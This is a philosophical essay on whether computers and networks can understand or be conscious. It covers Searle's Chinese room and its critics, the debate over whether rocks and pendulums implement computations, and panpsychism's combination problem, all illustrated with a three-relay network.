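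Chalmers therefore suggests weakening Searle's third premise to say that manipulating symbols by their form can never give meaning to those same symbols. This fits our intuitions about the room and leaves open that meaning could appear at a higher level. The weaker premise still applies to a traditional program, even though the computer stores ELEPHANT as a string of eight bits, because those bits always move together and any other eight would have done just as well. It also applies to some networks, such as one with a single unit for elephants and another for dogs, because the units the rules apply to also carry the meaning.

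Chalmers also argues that Searle's original premise is false, because a brain follows the laws of physics at the lowest level and still has mental contents. A neuron fires because of the signals it receives, not because of what they mean. This argument is less persuasive. Searle agrees that brains follow physical laws, and even that they can be described as running programs, but he denies that this is why they think. To refute him, we would need a system that had thoughts because of the rules it followed, and he doesn't accept that a brain is one.

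Chalmers gives us a good reason not to transfer our verdict about the room to a network, but no reason to believe that the network's patterns mean anything. He admits that it is a mystery how meaning could come from steps that are sensitive only to form, and says that the brain presents the same mystery. He also allows that the symbols in a traditional program might get their meaning from how they interact, which would make the difference between such programs and networks matter less than it first seems. Law (1994), in *Searle, Subsymbolic Functionalism and Synthetic Intelligence*, concedes more to Searle. She accepts the argument against traditional programs and places her hopes in systems whose architecture resembles the physical structure of the brain.

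### "No part understands"

Copeland's main objection is that the argument is invalid. The man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't imply that the system he belongs to fails to understand it, just as a firm may have foreign customers even if its cleaner has never sold anything abroad. Copeland isn't claiming that the room understands Chinese, and he thinks that Schank's program doesn't understand its stories.

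When Searle has the man memorise the rules, his argument becomes valid if we add the premises that the system is now part of the man and that if a person can't do something, no part of him can either. Copeland gives a counterexample to the second premise, in which researchers kidnap someone and imprint a program for proving theorems in logic on a small area of his brain. The theorems appear on a screen and he can't follow them, so part of him can prove theorems that he can't prove himself.

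Searle could say that this brain tissue produces proofs without understanding them, and that his principle was only meant to apply to understanding. But the restricted principle doesn't seem true either. Copeland imagines someone's liver being made to emulate a brain. Suppose instead that it grew into a second brain, made of working neurons, with the memories of a Chinese speaker. Part of this person would then understand Chinese, even though he didn't. Searle couldn't object that the new brain lacked the right causal powers. So the man's ignorance of Chinese can't rule out that a program he had memorised would understand it, although this example doesn't show that it would.

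The gym argument moves from the claim that no person in the gym understands Chinese to the claim that the gym doesn't, and then takes an additional step to the claim that the network the gym is simulating doesn't either. Copeland thinks this second move is also mistaken, and that Searle's own view of simulation shows why. Searle often says that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. If a simulation can lack what the original has, the gym might fail to understand Chinese even though the original network understands it. Copeland grants that the move would be valid if the simulation were exact, because an exact simulation of a computation is the same computation. But he doubts that people with tokens could produce one on the scale required, and says that if we stipulate that they can, we have no firm intuitions about what such a strange world would be like.

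Suppose only three people are in the gym, playing A, B and C, and the state 101 is their answer to some question. The premise is that none of them understands what 101 means, and the conclusion is that the network doesn't understand it either. We can test this inference on a property that is easier to check.

When the network is at 101, A reads that B is off and C is on. A would read the same at 001, but 101 leads to 111 and 001 leads to 100, so A's reading doesn't determine the network's next state. Neither does B's reading, which would be the same at 111, or C's, which would be the same at 100. The state of the whole network does determine it, so it would be wrong to argue that the whole can't determine the next state because no unit's reading does.

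Suppose that one person memorises the three rules and runs the network in her head. The argument now draws a conclusion about a part of her from a premise about her as a whole, which is no more reliable than reasoning from part to whole. For example, the network in her head ends up alternating between 100 and 001, but she does not alternate between those states herself.

The version of Searle's argument that he sets out in premises avoids both steps. The table of rules is formal, and we can't learn from it what 101 is about. If form is never sufficient for content, then the table isn't sufficient for the network to understand anything, and this conclusion doesn't depend on what any unit understands. Copeland's objection doesn't affect this version of the argument. But we still need a reason to believe that form is never sufficient for content, and the room and the gym were supposed to provide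 one.

The trio almost certainly doesn't understand 101 as a group, but we can't infer this from facts about each person. Similarly, we can't infer that a network has no experience just because none of its units has any. A functionalist needs that inference to fail, but also needs a positive reason to think some networks have experience.

### Large language models

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, defend Searle and connect his argument with recent work by Alexander Lerchner. A robot's sensors turn light and pressure into numbers, its controller calculates with them, and its motors turn the results into movement. According to Lerchner, the controller is therefore as cut off from the world as the man in the room, and adding a camera doesn't help. A language model that only receives text would be at least as cut off. Bishop (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid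 and causal reasoning wont fix it*, had already concluded that computing doesn't give any machine understanding, even one that runs a neural network. But the claim about the controller is again about one part of a system, and the visual areas of a brain receive no light either. Bishop and Nasuto therefore need a further difference between brains and computers, and they find it in metabolism and the way living things organise themselves. They don't rule out that an artificial system could have what is required.

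Chalmers's reply seems to apply to language models too, because they calculate with long lists of numbers, most of which don't represent anything by themselves. It would answer Searle's argument against them without showing that they understand or experience anything. Chandaria and colleagues built a probability model and applied it to current language models, varying their reading of the evidence and the weight they gave to different levels of description. The probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8. The researchers stress that this range illustrates how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions and is not an empirical estimate. Someone who accepts Searle's third premise would give little weight to the level of computation and would have to look for signs of consciousness in the hardware.

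## Is the computation in the network or only in our description of it?

Functionalists assume that a system has a particular organisation, regardless of who describes it. If any object could be described as running any program, and no description were more correct than another, a brain would have no organisation that a rock lacked. Either rocks would have minds like ours, or organisation would not be what makes brains conscious. And since a person's pain doesn't depend on how anyone interprets her, an organisation that existed only in an interpretation could not be the basis of her pain.

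### The rock and the wall

Putnam later turned against the functionalism he had helped found. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that every ordinary physical system implements, or actually runs, every finite-state automaton (a machine with a finite number of states). In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) goes through the proof, which we can apply to the three-unit network.

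Putnam argues that a rock is never in exactly the same total state twice, because radiation from outside keeps changing it. So we can call the states it passes through between 12:00 and 12:01 s₁, those in the next minute s₂, and so on up to s₇, which ends at 12:07. If the network starts at 010, its first seven states are 010, 101, 111, 110, 100, 001 and 100. We label s₁ "010", s₂ "101", and so on. Both s₅ and s₇ get the label "100", so the rock counts as being in 100 when it is in either of them. Under these labels, the rock has gone through the network's states in the right order. With more and shorter intervals, we could match the rock's states to a brain's in the same way.

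Searle made a similar claim in less detail. *The Architecture of Mind as a Network of Networks* (Dodig-Crnkovic, 2016) quotes him as saying that for any program and any sufficiently complex object, some of the object's states can be mapped onto the program's formal structure. His example was the wall behind him, which on some interpretation is running the word processor WordStar. In *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, Shagrir warns that a human being and a rock would then have the same functional organisation.

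The computation may seem to come entirely from the labels. A forum post, *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, points out that a list of consecutive integers would "implement" any program in the same way, with each number standing for one step. One could also object that "s₅ or s₇" isn't a natural state of a rock. Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection because he knows of no suitable objective line between natural and unnatural states, and whether something has a mind should be an objective matter.

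### Testing a pendulum

A pendulum is a better candidate than the rock. The network ends by alternating between 100 and 001, so if we label the pendulum's left swing 100 and its right swing 001, the pendulum seems to be running the network. We can choose these labels before we see what the pendulum does, and it will keep up the pattern for as long as it swings.

Chalmers replies that matching one run isn't enough. Each of the eight rows in the network's table is a conditional of the form "if the network were in this state, it would pass to that one." To implement the network, a physical system must make all eight conditionals true, including those for states that never occur in this run. The pendulum matches only two rows. Nothing about it corresponds to 010, for example, so it doesn't satisfy the conditional that takes 010 to 101. Even the transitions the rock did make were not reliable.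 If the sun had come out at 12:03, the rock might have passed into a state for which we had no label.

Chalmers then shows that this first test is easier to pass than it looks. Suppose we attach to the pendulum a counter that shows a new number at each swing and a dial that stays wherever we set it. We can then label each combination of counter reading and dial setting as follows.

| | Count 1 | Count 2 | Count 3 | Count 4 | Count 5 | Count 6 | Count 7 |
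|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | 010 | 101 | 111 | 110 | 100 | 001 | 100 |
| Dial at 2 | 011 | 101 | 111 | 110 | 100 | 001 | 100 |
| Dial at 3 | 000 | 000 | 000 | 000 | 000 | 000 | 000 |

All eight states of the network now appear, and if the counter keeps going, each is reliably followed by the correct next state. Chalmers proves that a clock and a dial can in this way implement any automaton that has no inputs.

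Requiring the system to respond to inputs helps but does not solve the problem. Suppose one machine outputs zero whatever number we give it, and another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero anyway. If we add a dial and a recorder of all its inputs to the first machine, we can label its states so that it counts as implementing the second machine's computation. Anything with the right outward behaviour, a dial and a recorder would then have the right organisation, and functionalism would differ little from behaviourism.

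For the second test, Chalmers requires A, B and C to correspond to separate regions of the physical system, each of which could be in either of its states whatever the others were doing. Three relays pass. The pendulum fails because the same bob has to be A when it is on the left and C when it is on the right, and nothing in it is B. In state 101, A and C are both on, but the bob can't be on both sides at once. The counter and dial fail too. When the count is 5 and the dial is at 1, the state is 100, and switching on B alone should give 110. We can get 110 by turning the counter back to 4, but there is no separate part for B that we could switch on.

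By this test, the single-dial machine that stepped through 2, 5, 7, 6, 4 and 1 did not implement the network either, although its readings encoded the right states. That machine was our closest physical counterpart to a monad, which has no parts. A monad could therefore follow the network's history but could not implement the network.

Chalmers admits that his account is unfinished. Some impostors still count under it as implementing the network. In one, each of three parts records the previous state of all three. These records contain enough information for us to label every part correctly, whatever state the system started in. The system triples in size at every step, so after a hundred steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. No such system will ever exist, but Chalmers thinks it shouldn't count even in principle, and he leaves open exactly what rules it out. The account may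 also be too strict, because an ordinary computer moves data around its memory and may not keep A in one place.

Still, the tests are strict enough to exclude rocks and walls. A brain's organisation involves billions of parts that depend on one another in specific ways, and very few objects have anything like it.

### Do the unused rows matter?

When the network alternates between 100 and 001, six rows of its table are unused. Bishop (2002) argues in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that unused rows can't affect what a system feels.

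Bishop imagines a robot looking at a red square and repeatedly reporting its colour. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that its program is organised as Chalmers requires and gives it an experience of bright red. Since the input is fixed, the program follows a single path and never takes the alternatives at each branching point. Bishop deletes these alternatives one at a time until the robot can only go through one sequence of states, like clockwork. If the clockwork robot feels nothing, one of the deletions must have changed the experience, even though each removed only something that was never going to happen.

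We can do the same to the three-unit network while it alternates. B is always off, so we replace it with a relay that is stuck off. A turns on only when C was on, so we wire A to copy C, and we wire C to copy A. The relays continue exactly as before, but five of the eight rows no longer describe the network. For example, from 101 it would now stay at 101 instead of going to 111.

Chalmers answers that the clockwork robot is no longer sensitive to its input, so it lacks the original's organisation. Bishop replies by imagining a fault in the original robot's camera system that keeps the image of a red square in memory whatever is in front of the camera. The robot is now insensitive to what is in front of it, but its program reads the same data as before, so Bishop argues that its experience should be the same. This reply isn't decisive, because the faulty robot's program would still respond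 differently if the data changed, whereas the clockwork robot's would not.

Bishop concludes that if the first robot is conscious, then so is any physical system whose states we can label to match that run, which includes practically everything. He takes this to refute functionalism. He calls the argument "dancing with pixies", where the pixies are the minds we would have to attribute to every rock.

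The deletions don't make the network equivalent to a rock, though. In the pruned network, A still turns on because C was on, and C because A was. They are two things acting on each other, and no further deletion would turn them into one pendulum. To get from the pruned network to a rock, Bishop assumes that the hardware is irrelevant so long as we can assign it the same sequence of states. That assumption is incompatible with Chalmers's second test. Someone could therefore concede that the idle rows make no difference and hold that experience depends on what the separate parts actually do to one another. This avoids the pixies, but it gives up the idea that implementing the right table is what matters.

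Tim Maudlin's "Computation and Consciousness" (1989) makes the problem of idle rows harder to avoid. His imaginary machine, Olympia, has a simple mechanism that runs through one fixed sequence and spare machinery that would take over if anything departed from it. We could build a small version with our relays. A turning drum, like the one in a music box, flips A and C back and forth, and the original wiring takes control only if the relays enter a state outside the drum's sequence. With the wiring in place, all eight rows are true. If we cut it, most of them become false, although the moving parts carry on as before. If experience depended on implementing the whole table, cutting wires that carried no signal could end the experience.

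Chalmers mentions Maudlin's argument in a note and says it needs its own full treatment. He does insist that conditionals of this kind are part of having a computational organisation. A videotape of his life would go through the right sequence, he says, but it would not be a cognitive system, because thinking requires being able to respond in more than one way. That seems right about thinking, but it is less clear that a pain I feel now depends on how I would have responded to something that didn't happen. A functionalist can accept that it does, arguing that a capacity is a real feature of a system even when unused, or can look to actual causes instead. The first option makes experience depend on idle wires. The second requires explaining why a drum that drives A and C is worse than A and C driving each other.

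### Who chooses the labels?

In 2026, critics of computationalism rely less on the example of rocks and more on the choice of labels. Bishop and Nasuto describe an electronic gate that outputs 5 volts if both its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means "true", it is an AND gate. If 0 volts means "true", the same gate is an OR gate, because its output is true whenever at least one input is. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that what a device computes always depends partly on an observer.

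The same thing happens to our network if we swap 1 and 0 throughout. A becomes an AND gate and B an OR gate, while C turns on when A and B match. The step from 101 to 111 becomes a step from 010 to 000. Unlike the labels on the pendulum, the new labels pass both of Chalmers's tests, so the relays implement two networks at once.

A functionalist can answer that the two tables describe one pattern with its labels exchanged. In both, eight states are connected in the same way, and three parts have the same effects on one another. If experience depends on the pattern, it doesn't matter which voltage we call "true". Chalmers accepts that most systems implement more than one automaton, but holds that whether a system implements any particular one is still an objective question. Bishop and Nasuto concede in a note that more complex systems have fewer consistent readings, though they say that some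 choice always remains.

In the harder cases, one system implements automata with different patterns. Shagrir thinks these cases undermine the claim that implementing the right automaton is enough for a mind, since a single system might then have several minds. Chalmers is willing to accept two minds in one machine, and expects them if a computer runs two sufficiently advanced programs at once. It would be stranger if a second mind came just from dividing up the same voltages differently.

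Lerchner (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, makes the stronger claim in *The Abstraction Fallacy* that computation can't produce consciousness because it presupposes it. Voltages vary continuously, and a change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, but a computer scientist treats both voltages as the same symbol. Lerchner grants that a circuit can settle into stable states by itself, but argues that turning those states into a finite alphabet takes a "mapmaker", a living agent who already has experiences and concepts. His example is a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages, which could represent a melody, the same melody backwards or a stream of share prices. He thinks nothing in the device makes one reading more correct than another.

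The melody example shows that voltages have no meaning by themselves. But meaning isn't part of Chalmers's tests, and he already agrees that a single run, such as one series of voltages, is not enough. The argument about alphabets is more interesting, but a functionalist can reply that the relays themselves group voltages. If B responds in the same way to 2.0 and 2.1 volts from A, the difference has no effect on the network, whether or not anyone has named the two voltages. It takes a mind to describe this as computation, but the process happens without anyone describing it, just as a storm does.

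Lerchner also argues that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, never because anything hurts. This is true, but the same could be said of a neuron. Lerchner thinks that a brain's experience is part of its physical constitution and so can have effects, while a computer's symbols get their meaning from outside. He needs to establish that difference, and the gate's behaviour doesn't do so.

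Some philosophers try to make computation independent of the observer by tying it to mechanisms. Marcin Miłkowski, for example, appeals to evolution, arguing that a brain process computes something if doing so is its role in keeping the organism alive. Bishop and Nasuto answer that natural selection favours mechanisms that work, and that a working mechanism can still be described as more than one computation. *Computation in Context* (2024) takes the middle position that a system computes only relative to a scheme for labelling its states, but that there can be good reasons for choosing one scheme, and that once we have chosen it, what the system computes is not trivial. This might be enough for cognitive science, but it is not obviously enough for consciousness unless the reasons for choosing a scheme lie in the system and not in our purposes.

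Even if the computation is really in the network, it doesn't follow that the network has experiences. Following Searle, Lerchner notes that a computer simulating photosynthesis makes no glucose. Chandaria and colleagues reply that a simulated calculator does calculate, and that digital money is real money. Photosynthesis depends on particular chemicals, while calculation can be done in silicon, gears or carbon. Whether a simulated mind would feel anything depends on whether consciousness is more like photosynthesis or calculation, and they argue that comparing a simulated mind to simulated photosynthesis assumes an answer.

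## If every unit has experience, can the experiences combine?

Panpsychists think that the basic constituents of matter have experience, however faint. Goff gives a common reason for this view in *The Phenomenal Bonding Solution to the Combination Problem*. Physics describes what an electron does, such as resisting acceleration and repelling other electrons, but not what an electron is apart from what it does. He thinks all we know about the inner nature of matter is that the matter we are made of is conscious, and that the simplest hypothesis is that the rest is conscious too.

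One could reply that electrons may have an inner nature that nobody has any idea of. But even if Goff is right, that would show only that the brain is full of tiny experiences, none of which is your experience of a sunset.

### A hundred feelings

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the philosopher and psychologist William James argued that small experiences could never add up to a larger one. He was criticizing the "mind-dust" theory, which holds that our mental states are compounds of elementary ones. However closely we pack a hundred feelings together, he says, each remains "the same feeling it always was", cut off from the rest. If a feeling that belonged to the whole group appeared, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling, and nobody could have deduced it from the first hundred. He makes the same point about minds with the example of twelve men who are each given one word of a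 sentence. Even if each man thinks hard about his word, nobody is thinking of the whole sentence, however tightly we pack the men together.

James leaves room for a "curious physical law" that would produce the extra feeling whenever the hundred came together, and some panpsychists accept a law of this kind. But then the hundred feelings cause the new one without grounding it. Seager (2010), in *Panpsychism, Aggregation and Combinatorial Infusion*, points out that if we have to accept such a law, we could just as well suppose that consciousness arises by law from matter that feels nothing. Coleman's *Combination for Panpsychists* argues similarly that panpsychism was attractive because it seemed able to explain where minds come from, and that it loses this advantage if it can't explain how experiences combine.

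Goff notes that James had a more general reason for his view, which is that he thought nothing combines. James says that water is just hydrogen and oxygen atoms in a new position, and that its new properties are the atoms' joint effects on other things, such as our sense organs. He thinks a sum exists only for someone who takes the units together, which is close to what Leibniz said about the flock of sheep. Chalmers, in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, finds this easy to reject, since most philosophers think that molecules exist whether or not anyone observes them. But people who have no doubts about molecules still find the argument about the hundred feelings persuasive, so feelings may be a special case.

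### Subjects, qualities and structure

Seager gave the combination problem its name in 1995. Chalmers divides it into three.

If each unit of the three-unit network feels what it reads, there are three subjects. One problem is explaining how there could also be a fourth subject that experiences the whole of a state such as 101.

Another problem is explaining the variety of experience. Physics recognises only a few basic properties, such as mass and charge. If the inner nature of each is a kind of experience, there should be only a few basic kinds, yet people experience a vast range of colours, sounds, smells and pains. Chalmers calls this the palette problem, because it is like asking how a handful of paints could produce every picture in a gallery.

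The last problem is that experience and the brain are structured differently. When you look at a chessboard, your experience has a square layout with dark patches next to light ones. The cells that make this experience possible lie in folded tissue, and even the brain's maps of the visual scene don't match the visual field closely. If a particle's experience has the same structure as its physical properties, we would expect the combined experience of many particles to be structured like a brain, but nobody experiences a chessboard that way.

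Many proposed solutions address only how subjects combine. Chalmers stresses that a panpsychist needs compatible answers to all three problems.

### Does a group of subjects guarantee another?

We can turn the problem about subjects into an argument, following the versions that Goff and Chalmers give.

1. For any group of subjects with certain experiences, we can coherently conceive of those subjects having those experiences while no other subject exists.
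2. If we can coherently conceive of this, it is possible.
3. So no group of subjects guarantees that there is a further subject.
4. If the experiences of the particles in your brain grounded yours, they would guarantee that you existed as a subject.
5. So they don't ground yours.

Chalmers points out that, strictly, the argument should also cover the physical facts about how the subjects are arranged. Including these facts makes little difference to how convincing the argument seems, because we can still conceive of A, B and C having their three experiences, wired together exactly as they are, without there being a fourth experience.

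Goff used to support the argument by comparing subjects with Lego bricks. He held that seven bricks stacked on top of one another must form a tower, but that seven subjects who each see one colour of the spectrum needn't form an eighth who sees white. He has since decided that the comparison fails as it stands. Someone who believes, like James, that nothing combines can say without contradiction that there are seven stacked bricks and no tower. So the first premise has a true counterpart for bricks, although few people would conclude that a tower is something in addition to the stacked bricks.

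Goff now locates the difference in the second premise. Conceiving of something doesn't always show that it is possible. For example, we can conceive of water that isn't H₂O, but only because the ordinary concept of water doesn't tell us what water is. He proposes that conceivability is a reliable guide to possibility when we completely understand what we are conceiving of. Having the concept of a Lego brick doesn't give us that understanding, because we would also have to know what plastic is. But he thinks that when we attend to a pain, we grasp what it is to feel that way. So, on his view, we can infer possibility from conceivability for feelings but not for bricks.

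Many materialists deny that we learn what pain is by attending to it. They think pain is a brain state, and that we think about pain without knowing that it is one. Panpsychists can't easily say the same, because many of them rejected materialism on the grounds that we can conceive of a body physically just like ours with no experience. If conceivability counts against materialism, it should also count against panpsychism.

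However, the argument requires us to understand the relations between the subjects as well as the three experiences, and knowing what pain feels like doesn't tell us what those relations are in themselves. Goff's own solution uses this gap in our understanding.

### Points of view that exclude one another

According to the argument so far, the small subjects do not guarantee a larger one, though one might still exist alongside them. Coleman (2013) claims in *The Real Combination Problem* that subjects cannot combine at all.

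Suppose one subject sees only red, another sees only blue, and together they make up a third, who sees both. *Quantum panprotopsychism and the structure and subject-summing combination problem* (Gambini and Pullin, 2024) summarises Coleman as saying that a point of view depends on both what a subject experiences and what it doesn't. The first subject's point of view is therefore red and nothing else, and the second's is blue and nothing else. If both points of view survive in the third subject, it has to see only red, only blue, and both together, which is impossible. If they don't survive, the third subject has replaced the other two and isn't made of them.

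This conclusion seems hasty, because a whole needn't share the limits of its parts. A library can contain one book written only in English and another written only in French without itself being limited to either language. In our network, A's experience leaves out whether A itself is on. An experience of the whole of 101 would include that fact without contradicting A's experience.

Coleman could answer that books are the wrong comparison, because a library doesn't have to be a book, whereas the large subject has to have a point of view. But having its own point of view doesn't obviously require it to have A's as well. At most, it follows that the large subject can't take on A's experience together with A's ignorance of everything else. Roelofs (2015) defends a view of this kind in *Combining Minds*, arguing that a weaker form of exclusion is enough to keep experiences private and lets a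 whole share the experiences of its parts.

So Coleman's argument is strongest against panpsychists who claim that the small points of view survive as the large subject's own, but those who claim only that the experiences survive must still explain why a single subject would have them all.

### A bond between subjects

Goff proposes that subjects form a larger subject when they stand in a special relation, which he calls phenomenal bonding. When we imagine three subjects that don't form a fourth, we imagine them close together or affecting one another, but we may be leaving out this relation.

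Physics may have room for a relation that combines experiences. Chalmers points out that physics describes the mathematical structure of space and causation but leaves open what they are in themselves, just as it does with electrons. So the inner nature of being near something, or of affecting it, could be a relation between experiences. An obvious candidate is co-consciousness, the relation between two experiences that someone has together, such as seeing green while smelling cabbage.

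It is hard to make the bond produce subjects of the right size. Suppose that a thing bonds with whatever it affects. In our network, A bonds with B, B with C, and A with C. If the bond carries over from one pair to the next, all three form one subject. But the relays also interact with their power supply and the surrounding air, which interact with other things, so the subject would soon include most of the universe. If the bond doesn't carry over, we get three subjects of two units each, none of which has the whole of 101.

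Roelofs's draft *How to Combine Experiential Subjects* adds a third unwelcome possibility. If bonding leaves the smaller subjects in place, your brain is a subject, but so is your brain minus any one neuron. Many of these subjects would be as intelligent as you, and you would probably be one of them. A panpsychist needs a rule that puts a subject's boundary where we think it is. One might say that bonding occurs only where a system integrates information, but Chalmers objects that integration isn't a basic physical relation. If it depends on more basic relations, we would have to explain how those combine to form the bond.

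Bonding also does little for the other two problems. If A feels one quality and B another, experiencing them jointly produces two qualities, not a new one. And if the bond is the inner nature of space, the resulting experience should have the layout of the brain. Chalmers still considers bonding one of the more promising approaches, because nobody has surveyed all the relations that might work. But bonding is currently defined only as whatever relation would solve the problem.

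### Experiences that belong to more than one subject

Roelofs wants the large subject to consist of small ones that continue to exist. He first warns against a version of the problem that is too easy, in which experiences combine within one subject. For example, your visual experience is part of your total experience, but nobody thinks a separate person has only the visual part. Panpsychists need a subject whose parts are themselves subjects.

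He proposes that one experience can belong to both a part and the whole. If your hand is in your pocket and holds a coin, that one coin is in both your hand and your pocket. Similarly, A's experience of B off and C on could belong to both A and the network. There would be no hundred-and-first feeling in James's sense, because the large subject would have the same hundred feelings that the small subjects have between them.

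We also have to explain why the whole should inherit its parts' experiences. Perhaps all wholes do, or only those whose parts are suitably connected. Chalmers objects that neither principle seems to follow from what experiences are. We can conceive of A having its experience without the network having it, so either principle looks like an unexplained addition to the theory. By contrast, once we know where the coin, the hand and the pocket are, we can work out that the coin is in the pocket.

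Even if the network has all three experiences, it might have them the way you would have three unrelated thoughts, without experiencing 101 as a single pattern. Roelofs answers with an analogy to perception. When you look at the front of a mug, you sense that it has a back, although you don't see it. Roelofs suggests that each experience in a unified field points in this way to the others it goes with.

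This describes unity well, but it is hard to apply to very simple units. Part of B's experience is that A is on, but A doesn't register its own state. For A's experience to point to B's, it would have to contain a hint of something A doesn't register. Roelofs could say that units experience more than they register, but then we could no longer tell what a unit experiences from its place in the network. He claims to have shown only that the idea of people being made of conscious parts makes sense, not that it is true.

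### Fusion

James assumes that the hundred feelings are still there after we pack them together. Seager drops this assumption and suggests that small subjects can merge into a large one that absorbs them, a process he calls combinatorial infusion. The large subject would depend on what its ingredients were like, but they would no longer exist separately. It would be a "large simple", his term for something extended or complex in character that has no parts.

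Seager's model for this kind of merging is a black hole, as physicists described it before quantum theory. Anything can collapse into one. Its mass, electric charge and angular momentum (how much it spins) then describe it completely. The ingredients fix these quantities, so we don't need an extra law to explain where they come from, but nobody could find the ingredients inside the black hole. Seager grants that real black holes are probably different, but he needs the example only to show that such merging is coherent.

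Coleman's argument doesn't threaten fusion, since the small points of view don't have to survive. But Chalmers doubts that fusion is a kind of combination. If the small subjects exist first and the large one exists later, the small ones cause the large one but aren't parts of it, just as the egg and sperm you came from aren't parts of you now. Fusion would then be a law of nature by which some subjects produce another, which James had already allowed. Hedda Hassel Mørch, who also defends fusion, replies that this causal connection could be intelligible rather than a brute fact. If she is right, fusion would be less mysterious than James's curious law, although the small subjects still wouldn't ground the large one.

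It is also unclear what happens to the matter when experiences merge. When A, B and C form a conscious network, the three relays don't disappear. They have to keep their separate states, because A turns on only if B or C is on, and a network whose units had merged would stop working. Seager admits that there is little evidence of anything like physical merging in the brain, and suggests that experiences could merge while the cells do something more ordinary, such as firing in sync. But then A would still be a working relay with no experience of its own, while an identical relay in a drawer would have one. Whether a thing had experience would depend on its surroundings, which is odd if experience is supposed to be its inner nature.

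Donald Hoffman's theory of conscious agents describes fusion mathematically, which makes it easier to check what the merged agent inherits from the original ones.

### Qualities that nobody experiences

Coleman thinks we should stop looking for a way to combine subjects and give up the claim that the basic units are subjects. On the view he defends in *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism*, the world ultimately consists of qualities like the redness we experience, except that nobody experiences them. Chalmers classes this as a form of panprotopsychism, on which the basic properties of matter aren't experiences but can together make up experiences. James later held a similar view, describing a basic "pure experience" that was not yet either mind or matter.

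The view avoids the problem of the hundred feelings, because the units have no points of view. But it has to explain how anyone comes to be aware of the qualities. Coleman answers that a creature is aware of a quality when the quality plays the right functional role in it. In our network, unit A might have an unfelt redness when it is on, and if B and C respond to it in the right way, the redness becomes part of someone's experience.

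Chalmers objects that we can conceive of the redness and all the responses to it without any awareness. Whether or not this refutes Coleman, it shows how much his position has changed. Panpsychists started with units that have experiences so that they wouldn't have to explain how organising things that aren't subjects could produce a subject. Coleman has to explain this again, and the qualities don't help him do it. They might help him explain why seeing red feels like this and not like something else. A functionalist has to explain that too, but Coleman can say that the quality was there from the beginning.

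The idea of an unexperienced redness may not make sense. People who think of redness as a way things look will say that nothing can look red unless it looks red to someone. Coleman has to deny this and hold that a quality is distinct from awareness of it.

### More paints, and a different canvas

Removing the subjects doesn't add to the range of basic qualities. Red and white make pink when they mix in the same place, but not when a red book and a white book sit on the same shelf. Similarly, if one subject experiences red and another experiences white, we can't expect an experience of pink unless something has both experiences. So any account of how qualities mix depends on an answer to the problem about subjects.

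Pat Lewtas suggested that the units have many basic kinds of experience. If every quality we experience already occurs in some unit, we don't have to explain how qualities mix, only how the large subject acquires them. But physics needs just a few properties to explain what particles do. If electrons have dozens of kinds of experience, most of these either have no effect or affect the electrons in ways that physicists have never noticed. In the first case, your headache may play no part in making you say that your head hurts. In the second, the true laws of physics are much more complicated than the ones we know.

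Chalmers thinks the best option is to look for the structure of experience in information instead of in space. Putting the relays A, B and C in a row, in a triangle or in three different cities changes the distances between them, but A still reads B and C, and the table of eight rows stays the same. If the network's experience depends on which relays read which, it won't reflect how they are laid out. Similarly, although nothing in your head is square, your experience of a chessboard may match the information your brain holds about the board.

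This fits human experience better, but it doesn't fit well with Goff's reason for being a panpsychist. On that view, experience is the inner nature of the properties that physics describes, so we would expect it to follow mass, charge and distance. Physically, the pattern of which units read which others is only one of many patterns in the same matter. We could add a law that experience follows this pattern, but then the experience of the whole would depend on that law as well as on the experiences of the parts.

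### Starting with the universe

Cosmopsychism holds that the universe as a whole is the basic subject, and that your experience derives from its experience. Experiences then don't have to combine, but Chalmers argues that we instead have to explain how one subject divides into many, which he thinks is just as hard.

In the network, we would begin with a subject that experiences the whole of 101. Its experience includes B off and C on, but this doesn't explain A, which is supposed to be a subject that experiences only B off and C on. An experience can have parts that belong to no separate subject, as Roelofs's remark about your visual experience shows. We still need to explain why any subject experiences part of 101 without the rest. Similarly, you don't know what your neighbour is feeling, so if the universe feels what both of you feel, we need to explain what separates your experience from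 your neighbour's.

Cosmopsychists have one advantage, which is that many philosophers find it easier to understand how one whole could have several aspects than how several things could become truly one. Leibniz thought that even a single monad contained endless variety. But an aspect isn't the same as a point of view, since pitch and loudness are aspects of a musical note and neither has a point of view.

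### Do entangled particles form one subject?

The physicists Rodolfo Gambini and Jorge Pullin think that the combination problem comes from assuming that wholes relate to their parts as they do in classical physics, where the states of the parts determine the state of the whole. In quantum mechanics this isn't always so. Two particles can be in an entangled state in which their total spin is definitely zero, although neither particle has a definite spin in any direction. Gambini and Pullin emphasise that such states are common. The electrons in most atoms are entangled with one another.

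They assign a simple kind of feeling, which falls short of consciousness, to every physical system in a definite quantum state. When two such systems interact and become entangled, neither has a definite state of its own. There is then only one state, so they conclude that there is only one subject. Two systems that never interact remain two subjects. This is a version of fusion, with the advantage that the merging follows from the known laws of physics. Gambini (2025) says in *Quantum panprotopsychism and a consciousness-centered universe* that this approach makes the problem about subjects easy to solve.

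They also use entanglement to enlarge the palette of possible qualities. Three relays, each on or off, are always in one of eight states. But describing three entangled particles, whose spins can each be up or down, takes eight numbers, one for each combination, and every further particle doubles the count. They argue that this leaves room for all the qualities we experience.

If the brain contains the right entangled states, this answers part of James's argument, because entangled particles don't each remain what they always were. But the step from one state to one subject depends on the assumption that each state has a single feeling, which doesn't come from quantum mechanics. The paper itself says that entanglement couldn't explain experience without such an assumption. Having a very large number of states also isn't the same as having a variety of qualities. A long enough row of light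 switches has more states than anyone could count, but their number doesn't tell us which of them would feel like the smell of coffee.

The proposal requires entangled molecules or particles of light spread across large regions of the brain and connected to the nerve cells, and nobody has found them. Seager gives the usual reason for doubt, that entanglement is fragile in a warm, noisy place like the brain. Gambini makes his conclusion conditional on finding robust entangled states there. Entanglement could also spread too far, because interacting usually produces it. Chalmers observes that on some interpretations of quantum mechanics, only the universe as a whole has a state of its own, which would take us back to cosmopsychism.

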